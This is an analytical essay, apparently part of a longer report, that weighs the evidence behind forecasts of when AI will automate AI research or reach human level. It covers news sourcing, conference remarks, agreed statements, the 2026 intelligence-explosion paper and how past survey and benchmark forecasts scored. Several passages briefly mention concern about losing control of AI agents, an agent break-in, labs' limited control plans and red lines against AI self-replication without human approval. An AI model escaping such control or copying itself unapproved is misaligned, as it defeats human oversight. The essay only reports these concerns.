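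A warning can seem better supported than it is when several outlets repeat it from the same source. NDTV Profit and Cumhuriyet both drew on NBC News, so their stories count as one report. The accounts from Dublin are hardly more independent, since together they contain the recollections of two politicians. Interfax's *Лидеры стран ЕС обсудили в Дублине контроль передовых систем ИИ* relies on von der Leyen's press conference, McCurry quotes her and Martin, and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* draws on a Commission press release.

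Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that most researchers at the leading AI companies expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. She then reads an unattributed account of a meeting where researchers expressed this view, and she thinks such an account is three times as likely to appear if most researchers hold the view as if they don't. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. A second, independent account would raise them to 9:4, or 69%. But if the second account quotes the same engineer as the first, her probability should stay at about 43%.

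Under the Chatham House Rule, accounts of a meeting can't name the speakers, so a reader can't tell whether "a lab employee" in one article and "a researcher at a major company" in another are the same person, as they could if the sources were named.

Hinton's retelling of Christiano's warning carries the same risk of double counting, even though both are named. Hinton is an eminent scientist, and his fear is some evidence that the argument is good, but he presented no separate calculation behind the 18 months. Christiano's own evidence was also partly private. According to Infobae, he said that three researchers from METR spent weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and reached a similar conclusion about acceleration, but could not publish their results. A leader in Dublin might therefore have heard a conclusion three or four steps away from the data.

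Reports of closed meetings also tend to leave out dissent. All three announced speakers at the Capitol are known for their concern about AI risks, and the published accounts don't mention whether anyone there questioned their dates. Mensch might have raised similar doubts in Dublin, since his company had opposed calls for a slowdown earlier in the year, but the reports note his attendance and include almost nothing he said. Pariser describes a debate at The Curve in which both sides worried about regulating AI too much or too little, so people there plainly disagreed about policy. He mentions no objection to the 2027 scenario, although "most" implies that some people had one.

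The lack of reported objections may reflect writers' choices more than what happened in the meetings. A story about an expert warning leaders is shorter and easier to report than one that includes unconvinced leaders, whom the writer would first have to find. Politicians also choose what to report. Von der Leyen and Martin both emphasised Europe's leading role in regulating AI, which reflects well on the EU, and neither mentioned a timeline, though Hinton may not have given one.

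When a speaker is named, readers can try to weigh that person's interests, though they may not know their overall effect. Christiano leads a research organisation that works on AI safety, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and advises the US government. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that some safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo considered it cynical to stop at that explanation. Christiano's position at OpenAI could instead discourage him from making an alarming forecast, which would be awkward for the company.

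An unnamed AI lab leader at The Curve told either the audience or Pariser that the Hugging Face break-in had substantially increased his concern about losing control. Without his name, readers can't tell whether the remark is close to a confession, because his own company's agents were involved, or partly a criticism of a competitor whose agents were.

### What such accounts can support

A reader who trusts Pariser can conclude that some people at leading AI companies expect AI to take over much of AI research during 2027, and are willing to tell others so. One honest witness is enough to establish this, however wide the intervals above are. It matters because outsiders sometimes suspect that such views exist only in company publicity. The account doesn't show how common the view is or how confidently people hold it.

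Accounts of this kind also include practical details that no survey covers. A friend of Pariser's at a major AI company heard a rival company describe its plan for controlling its models, and told him it was basically the same as their own company's. The friend said that both companies had a plan for the next 14 months and that nobody had a reasonable one after that. Fourteen months from the conference is about December 2027, when the agents in the panel's scenario start to set the research agenda. One unnamed friend could be wrong about both companies, but the claim is specific enough for a journalist or regulator to ask the companies about it.

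A second panel that Pariser attended began by assuming that "clearly superhuman capabilities" would be available and in use by the third quarter of 2027. The panellists may have accepted this premise only to get the discussion started, so it can't be read as their forecast. But the organisers evidently thought it was worth discussing for an hour. By contrast, the Berkeley session at Davos in 2015 asked whether machines would make better decisions than people at all.

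Davos and The Curve attract such different people that this contrast shows little about how expert opinion has moved. Comparing the same conference over several years would be more useful. Pariser, who has written about two editions of The Curve, found that the main questions had not changed since 2025, but that cybersecurity, swarms of agents and "autonomous rogue corporations" had become more prominent. If the organisers published their panels' opening premises each year, readers could see which assumptions had become standard and which had dropped out, and participants could stay anonymous.

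## Named speakers, agreed texts and open letters

Some gatherings leave a record that names the experts involved. A speaker may publicly give a forecast that anyone can later hold them to, or a group of experts may sign a text. A text can have dozens of signatories but usually contains much less of a forecast than a speech does.

### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, discussed AGI in a livestreamed session at Davos. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, reminded each of them of a forecast he had made the year before and asked whether he stood by it. The World Economic Forum has published a machine-generated transcript. A second transcript, in the newsletter A Letter a Day, matches it on Amodei's earlier forecast and the start of his reply.

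| Speaker | Event | Date given | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A model does most, maybe all, of a software engineer's work from end to end | Six to 12 months (July 2026 to January 2027) | None |
| Amodei | AI is better than humans at everything | "Maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer" (2027, early 2028 or slightly later) | None |
| Hassabis | AI has all human cognitive capabilities | By the end of the decade | 50%, in the moderator's words |
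| Hassabis | AGI | "Like five to 10 years" (2031 to 2036) | None |

The moderator summarized Amodei's earlier prediction as a model that could do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, by 2026 or 2027. Amodei replied that he didn't think this would turn out to be "that far off". He expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help produce the next generation of models, which would then do the same even faster. He said that some Anthropic engineers no longer write code themselves. He acknowledged that AI can't speed up some parts of this loop, such as making chips, and that the process could easily take a few years, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

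Hassabis said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". He thinks coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a machine can verify the output, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. He said current systems also can't come up with a good question or theory, which he called the highest level of scientific creativity, and that there may be "one or two missing ingredients". He includes robotics in AGI, so hardware could slow the loop further.

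Hassabis's two dates don't fit together well. If he gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030, half of his probability falls before the period "five to 10 years away" begins. Minton Beddoes, not Hassabis, stated the forecast as 50% by 2030 in this session. He may have accepted her summary even though he would not have put it that way himself, or he may have been speaking loosely.

Amodei thought their disagreement came down to how quickly AI will be able to write the code that builds better AI. This makes the exchange more useful than two dates alone, because outsiders can watch for what would change either man's forecast.

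### What the speakers stood to gain

Minton Beddoes noted that Anthropic was raising money at an extraordinary valuation, and asked whether independent AI companies could last until they had enough revenue. Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025. A forecast that AI will soon be able to do everything makes it easier to believe that such growth will continue. Hassabis has less need to impress investors because his lab is part of Google.

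Amodei also used his forecast that AI could surpass humans within one to two years to argue that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. Without Chinese competition, he said, the American companies could agree to slow down. The argument is weaker if AGI is ten years away. The policy would also benefit Anthropic, which would face fewer strong competitors.

But an early date also has drawbacks for a company, because it frightens the public and gives governments a reason to regulate. Hassabis agreed that a backlash was a real risk and said that somewhat slower progress than even he forecasts might be good for society. His background may also affect his forecast. He has spent years applying AI to biology, so he may know better than Amodei how hard science is to automate, or he may overrate the kind of problem he works on.

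Both men also had a reputation for consistency to protect. Someone asked in front of an audience whether he stands by last year's forecast will find it easier to say yes. Their answers are therefore only weak evidence that a year of new information had not changed their beliefs.

Sceptics also have reputations to protect. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising claims about large language models, made a public bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-level discoveries, and Marcus bet that AI would manage fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. Being right would help his reputation as a critic, just as the early arrival of AGI would help Amodei's as a forecaster. The bet is still better evidence of what Marcus believes than most remarks made on stage, because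 he agreed in advance to specific tasks and a deadline.

A name makes a forecast easier to check only if the forecast is precise enough. "Maybe a little longer" gives Amodei room to be late without being wrong. Hassabis's 50% has a different problem. Under the usual squared-error score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, a 50% forecast earns

(1 − 0.5)² = (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25

whether or not the event happens. Nobody will be able to say in 2031 that the forecast was wrong. A forecast of 90% would score 0.01 if AGI had arrived and 0.81 if it hadn't. To learn much about Hassabis's judgement, one would need many forecasts from him, or at least the probabilities he gives for several different years.

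### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. That August, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, published an interim report.

The two chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, and about a large-scale loss of control. The group suggested explaining to the public why such radical outcomes were unlikely. It also wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some panellists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The report contains no date or numerical probability.

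The chairs summarised the panel's mood about an intelligence explosion as "overall skepticism". That phrase could describe a panel in which everyone gave it a 2% chance this century, or equally one in which most members gave it no chance and a few gave it 40%. The chairs wrote in their own names, so panellists who disagreed could not vote against any of the wording.

Seventeen years later, in the September 2026 paper, Horvitz and his 21 co-authors treat an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility that may be close. He may have changed his mind, but the two documents aren't enough to establish that. Someone who gave an explosion a 10% chance in both years could have called himself sceptical in 2009 and honestly signed a warning in 2026, because a 10% chance is low enough to doubt that something will happen but high enough to justify a warning if it would be a disaster.

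### The 90% rule at Asilomar, 2017

The Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same centre in January 2017. Its staff compiled proposed principles from existing reports on AI into a draft, which attendees commented on and revised in small groups. The institute then polled the attendees and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported. These became the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which several thousand people have since signed online.

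None of the principles gives a date or a probability for human-level AI, although the institute's poll in Puerto Rico two years earlier had produced dates. The closest is the "capability caution" principle, which begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The signatories include Hassabis and Yann LeCun, who has long doubted that current methods lead to human-level AI.

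A simple example shows why dates rarely survive this kind of drafting. Take twenty people whose median years for human-level AI are 2028, 2030, 2032 and so on up to 2066. They vote on sentences about when it will arrive:

| Sentence | Votes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| It will probably arrive by 2040 | 7 |
| It will probably arrive by 2048 | 11 |
| It will probably arrive by 2062 | 18 |
| It probably won't arrive before 2032 | 18 |

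Only the last two reach 90%. The most precise wording the group could agree on is therefore "probably between 2032 and 2062", and somebody would soon suggest "in the coming decades", which nobody could object to. The agreed text would then omit that seven people expect human-level AI by 2040 and that two expect it after 2062.

A high threshold also doesn't guarantee that many people accept the whole document. If a different tenth of the attendees rejects each of ten principles, everyone has rejected something. If people's objections were independent, and each of the 23 principles had exactly 90% support, only about 9% of attendees (0.9²³) would support all of them. Real objections probably cluster in the same few people, which would make the share much higher, but readers can't calculate it from the institute's threshold alone.

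### Statements across borders

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The scientists have met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since October 2023, and have published a joint statement each time. Participants sign as individuals, so anyone who objects can ask for different wording or leave their name off.

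The agreed statements are mostly about what governments and developers should do. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines, for example that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. People can support a red line without forecasting when the forbidden behavior will become possible, which probably makes agreement easier between people with very different timelines.

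The Venice statement of September 2024 comes close to giving a timeline. Its signatories say experts agree that AI matching and surpassing human intelligence is likely in the coming decades, and that many believe it is imminent. The first claim fits a forecast of 2027 as well as one of 2050. The second shows that experts differ on timing, which few agreed texts do, but "many" could mean a tenth of them or two thirds.

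Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report 2026, the UK government publishes it, and countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The report describes three outcomes up to 2030 as plausible, without giving probabilities: AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

A range that covers slower, equal and faster progress shows policymakers that experts take both a plateau and an acceleration seriously, whereas "in the coming decades" suggests a false agreement. The interim report that preceded the series, published by the UK government, had already set the aim of addressing differences between experts "with intellectual honesty". But such a wide range is very unlikely to be wrong, and it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend preparing for each case.

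The range may be the most the contributors could agree on. Chan and colleagues' citation of the 2026 report lists more than ninety names, including Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of superintelligence within years, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will transform society slowly, like earlier technologies. According to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed to an earlier edition, which made no policy recommendations.

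### What a signature commits a person to

A person who signs a text accepts its wording, but how much this reveals of their own opinion depends on the text and on their role. Being thanked as a reviewer reveals the least. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, thanks a review panel that included Bengio, Narayanan and Paul Christiano. It then states that the panel "only provided comments" and that the paper does not represent the panel's views, so being named there does not make Christiano a supporter of the paper.

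Open letters require more of each person, who must choose to sign, but signers usually can't change the wording. In May 2023 Hassabis and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They could both sign it while disagreeing by several years about when AGI would arrive. People could also sign it whether they thought the risk was 1% or 50%.

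More generally, suppose a text warns that some event is a serious possibility, and a person signs if they give the event at least a probability s. A signature then shows that

p ≥ s

where p is the person's own probability. If s is 5% for everyone, twenty signatures are compatible with an average forecast anywhere from 5% to 100%. More signatures show that more people have crossed the line, but not how far. And since each person has a different idea of what "serious" means, readers don't know where the line is.

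Signatures can still be informative. A person who signs something that could harm their employer probably means it, and many eminent names together show that an opinion is no longer embarrassing to hold. Critics can also ask each signatory for a forecast. Organisers could do this by asking everyone who signs to give a probability privately, then publishing the distribution beneath the text.

### The September 2026 paper

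The paper by Chan and colleagues is about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and development. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites it as a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and a programme at Cambridge University. Alan Chan of GovAI is the first author, and his co-authors could presumably ask for changes or withdraw their names. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit OpenAI or Anthropic, even though Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are co-authors.

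The authors give neither a date nor a probability for an intelligence explosion. They could hardly have done so, because they say in a note that defining one precisely is "tricky and remains an area for future work". Panellists had said much the same in 2009. The authors use "could" or "might" in nearly every claim about the explosion itself.

They are more specific about the step before it, writing that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They say "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. In a note, they base this date on METR's measurements of how long tasks take human experts when AI can complete them about half the time. That length has doubled roughly every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before.

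The result depends heavily on which pace one extends. Suppose AI systems could manage tasks of two working days in September 2026, 21 months before mid-2028:

| Doubling time | Growth by mid-2028 | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 128 times | About a year |
| 4 months | 38 times | Three to four months |
| 7 months | 8 times | About three weeks |

So mid-2028 is a reasonable reading of the recent trend but not of the longer one. Succeeding half the time at a measured task is also easier than automating a real project, where someone has to notice the failures. The sentence is therefore right to include the word "tentative", especially since the authors cite evidence that success on benchmarks can fail to raise productivity in practice.

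The other striking number is a speed. If AI fully automated AI research, and if certain historical estimates continued to hold, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The calculation uses a simple model in which A is the quality of AI software and

dA/dt = c A^(λ − β + 1)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much progress extra research labour brings, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and the first nine take about 17 months in total, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

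Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, so that their ratio r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The central estimates of r for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Chan and colleagues also warn that shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs lasting three months or more could hold progress back. The timeline starts only at full automation, for which no date is given.

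The 22 names on the paper add less independent support than their number suggests. Six of them, including Hinton and Bengio, also appear on the 2026 Safety Report, so counting the two documents as separate signs of alarm partly counts the same people twice. Some of the main evidence that AI is automating AI research comes from an Anthropic report that Clark co-wrote. That doesn't make the evidence wrong, and outsiders have few other sources for what happens inside the companies. Pachocki and Clark also signed a text that asks governments to consider embedding auditors in companies like their own, which is some reason to think they take the risk seriously.

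### How reports put the dates back

GovAI's summary page, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, omits the mid-2028 date and refers instead to "some experts" who think full automation could come within the next few years. The paper said only that readers should take this possibility seriously, so the summary turns a possibility into a view held by unnamed people.

News reports differed more. Stan kept both the year and the word "tentative". In South Korea, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) reported that the researchers believed AI could, within two years, automate most research projects that last months. The article gets the date nearly right, but it omits the extrapolations and adds "most". It presents a trend line that the authors had called tentative as the joint forecast of 22 scientists, none of whom had given a forecast.

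Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, writes that AI able to automate its own improvement "will" create an intelligence explosion, where the authors wrote "could". Olson gives no year and later explains that the authors consider an explosion far from certain, but a reader who stopped halfway would have taken the claim as a prediction.

The Chinese report by 董, *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, puts the five weeks in its headline, beside a warning that humanity's window may be short. The figure is the time that a year's worth of progress might take at some unknown future date, but beside that warning it looks like a deadline. The body of the article does explain that the figure assumes full automation and continued high returns to research. It also calls the figure an extreme case, although the authors calculated it from central estimates.

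HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*, notes that LeCun, often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, did not help write the paper. His absence would be informative if he had read a draft and refused to sign, but the article doesn't mention whether anyone asked him.

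## How earlier forecasts turned out

Agreed texts rarely contain a date that can be checked later, but surveys and panels have produced many. The most important forecasts, of human-level AI itself, still can't be scored because people disagree about whether it has arrived. Playtech reports that even after OpenAI's president hinted that GPT-6 Astra might begin the AGI era, 52.4% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while more than a fifth said it already existed.

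A forecaster's record can depend heavily on whether Astra counts as human-level AI. If it does, someone at the 2018 Prague conference who predicted human-level AI within ten years was right two years before the deadline. If it doesn't, that prediction can't be judged until 2028. Under the squared-error score, a person who gave AGI a 20% chance by 2027 scores a poor 0.64 if it has arrived and an excellent 0.04 if the deadline passes without it. Stricter definitions, such as the one for HLMI, leave less room for dispute.

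Forecasts of nearer milestones are easier to check. The AI Impacts surveys ask about dozens of these milestones, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, has asked for predictions of test scores only about a year ahead.

### The 2016 milestones

The first AI Impacts survey asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing simple computer programs. Levermore (2023) checked how many AI had managed six and a half years later. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year, so he allowed a year for implementation and compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years ahead. He judged that AI had publicly met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

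He then scored each forecast, rounding the researchers' probabilities down to the nearest one they had given. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, for example, he counted their forecast as 10%. His published table produces these groups:

| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Tasks met |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The average squared error is

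(6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) / 32 ≈ 0.21

Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Levermore also found that the researchers would have done worse if all the waits they predicted had been one and a half times as long (0.27) or two-thirds as long (0.29). When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was 0.31.

This is a respectable result, but someone who gave every task the same 31% chance, the share that AI met, would have scored 0.215. Nobody knew that share in 2016, and the rounding slightly worsens the researchers' score. Even so, the comparison suggests they judged the overall pace of progress better than which tasks would come first.

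In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same tasks in June 2023 by comparing when AI achieved each one with the researchers' 50% year. He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, although his table seems to show seven that were too early. AI learned to transcribe speech, write simple Python code and answer open-ended questions sooner than the researchers expected. It was overdue at folding laundry, phone banking and three kinds of video game, including Angry Birds. Levermore noticed the same pattern, with faster progress than forecast in text and code and slower progress in games and robotics.

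### The same tasks in 2022

AI Impacts asked about the 32 tasks again in the summer of 2022. By June 2023, according to Alexander, AI had managed nine of them before the new 50% year and none after it. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. All the new 50% years were 2024 or later, so a check that soon after the survey could find only forecasts that were too slow.

The researchers' probabilities are harder to defend, because they gave eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. If their probabilities had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever have been achieved that early. AI had already done some of the tasks before the survey went out. For example, a program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of winning the World Series of Poker by 2027. ChatGPT came out about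 three months after the survey closed and could do five more of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that many respondents in both surveys may have chosen a length of time that sounded reasonable, such as a few years for an easy task and fifty for a hard one, rather than forecasting a date. Someone who always says "six years" will seem accurate if the task takes six years, but will be far off if asked again just before it happens.

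The data partly support him. The typical 50% year moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. It wouldn't have moved if researchers had kept to the same dates, and it would have moved six years if they had kept it the same number of years ahead. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks across survey waves and found that 15 of the forecasts had moved later since 2016, in a period when most people thought AI was progressing quickly.

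### Benchmarks and revenue, 2025 and 2026

Forecasts about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, are easier to check than forecasts about milestones because nobody has to judge, for example, whether an essay is good enough. In late 2025 LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast.

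The test was small, however. According to a note to the institute's post, the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 14% means about two correct answers and 33% means five. If the 15 were a random sample of such problems, five correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The experts were wrong about the score, but their forecast may have been closer to the true success rate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025. That would be eight of 15 problems, but he doesn't explain why his figure is higher than the institute's.

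The panel's forecast of task length went out of date even faster. In spring 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

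The experts' figure roughly extends the older trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling every seven months, the pace before 2024. A doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. Todd, who sits on the panel, forecast six hours and thought in October that this was on track. He attributes his worst misses to the same caution. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster recent trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends.

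He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Not everyone underestimated the benchmarks. The newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly recruited through its own readers, to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more bullish than published researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their results, some of which appear here:

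| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

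Respondents predicted most benchmark scores well but underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would still have been too low from the correct starting figure, at most $19.2 billion.

Todd reports similar misses for 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. He concludes that nearly everyone except company leaders expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders' six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027* did comparatively well in his account, with events moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. In November Lifland and colleagues added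 that, if METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is right, AI is already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later.

Todd's verdict may change somewhat in January because, like the early grading of the 2022 survey, it came before the forecasts were due. A forecast for the end of 2026 can turn out too low before then, but hardly any can be shown to be too high until the year is over. Todd also picked the forecasts himself, although he included several of his own failures.

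### Mathematics

The largest apparent miss is in mathematics. According to Todd, the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm it. In October the company claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems.

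LEAP's experts were closer. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Helping substantially is much easier than solving one. Todd had given only a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027, because he thought original insight would be much harder for AI than difficult exercises with known answers.

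If the proof holds, researchers were wrong about both the date and the order of events. In the same survey, they had forecast HLMI for 2042 and a solution to the mathematics problem twelve years later.

### Dates that passed

Some forecasts predicted human-level AI too early. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, a little under a third of respondents expected it by 1992 and almost another third by 2022. The first group was wrong, and so was the second unless the systems of 2022 count as human-level. But AI Impacts points out that the median answer, fifty years, doesn't fit the common belief that early researchers were wildly optimistic. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, sixty years after the survey, the median will have been ten years too early.

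Respondents to several later surveys gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by some year between 2020 and 2025. It didn't arrive by 2025, but that doesn't show the forecasters were wrong, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. The surveys also all concern the same event, so this outcome counts as one observation, not one per survey.

It is too early to judge the forecasts from the Prague poll. Robitzski reports that 37% of respondents expected human-level AI "within ten years", or by 2028. Another 28% said within twenty years, or by 2038. One speaker jokingly named his sixtieth birthday, 8 December 2026.

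People often complain that forecasts always put human-level AI the same number of years away. Alexander cites a version of this complaint called Platt's Law, which sets the number at thirty. That is soon enough to interest an audience, but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired by then. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published predictions and found no clear difference between those of experts and non-experts. In both groups, the most common dates were 15 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts later split the same predictions into smaller groups and found that people working directly on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, a difference that is hidden when both are counted as experts.

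The surveys listed by AI Impacts, together with the 2024 wave that Portfolio describes, don't show such a cluster:

| Survey | 50% year (or median date) | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 2022 | 50 |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 2040 | 31 |
| Winter Intelligence Conference, 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Walsh, 2017: AI experts | 2061 | 44 |
| Walsh, 2017: non-experts | 2039 | 22 |
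| Stockholm and Prague, 2018 | 2074 | 56 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Expert and non-expert forecasts differed clearly in the 2017 survey, where 548 non-experts expected human-level AI 22 years sooner than 200 AI experts did. Surveys may also differ from published predictions because survey respondents answer when asked, while people who publish a date usually think they have something interesting to say.

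The distance between the survey and the forecast year hasn't stayed constant either. In the AI Impacts surveys, it fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, so the forecast year moved 19 years earlier. If respondents had only been repeating the same comfortable number of years, the forecast year would have moved eight years later.

Forecasts that swing back and forth are a warning sign even before anyone knows the outcome. People who use all the available evidence should change their forecasts only when they get new evidence, and they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. Alexander describes a Metaculus question on a fairly easy version of general AI. Its forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, and then gradually rose by about fifteen years for no obvious reason. It fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google published a model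 that mostly confirmed a known trend, but hardly changed in response to ChatGPT.

Metaculus has a better record on questions with a definite answer. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions in which its users clearly beat a simple rule based on past frequencies. On the 56 questions about AI, their advantage was about 30% smaller, though those questions may just have been harder.

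### Do slow benchmark forecasts mean slow timelines?

Experts who underestimate AI's test scores may also expect human-level AI too late, since they probably use similar reasoning for both forecasts. An expert who wrongly assumes that progress will return to its older, slower pace will slightly underestimate next year's score and expect human-level AI much too late. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, both experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

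The main objection is that benchmarks are much easier for AI to master than jobs. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. It also calls the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, "clean" because they give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Sarma and colleagues add that models often saturate leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions have leaked into the training data of many models. Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests that AI is already "smart" enough in one sense for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions about quantum physics, but that it gets confused, makes things up and doesn't understand its situation well.

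Revenue partly answers this objection, because companies can't raise it just by training a model to do well on benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated revenue even more than they underestimated scores on most benchmarks. They also underestimated use. According to Todd, most expected people to do 4% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But he says most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Customers may pay a lot for a tool that helps their staff even if it can't replace any of them.

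There's also a logical gap between doing well on most tasks and doing every task. HLMI requires all of them, so it arrives only with the slowest:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

where each Tᵢ is the year in which machines master one task. Suppose there are only three tasks, which experts expect in 2030, 2035 and 2045, and machines master them in 2026, 2028 and 2050. The experts were too slow on two of the three, but HLMI comes five years later than they forecast. The 2016 results had something of this pattern, with text and code early and laundry late.

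This is why the mathematics result, if it holds up, should count for more than another benchmark result. Researchers had expected this ability to be among the very last to arrive, so they can't dismiss it as easy, though it is still weak evidence about physical tasks such as doing laundry.

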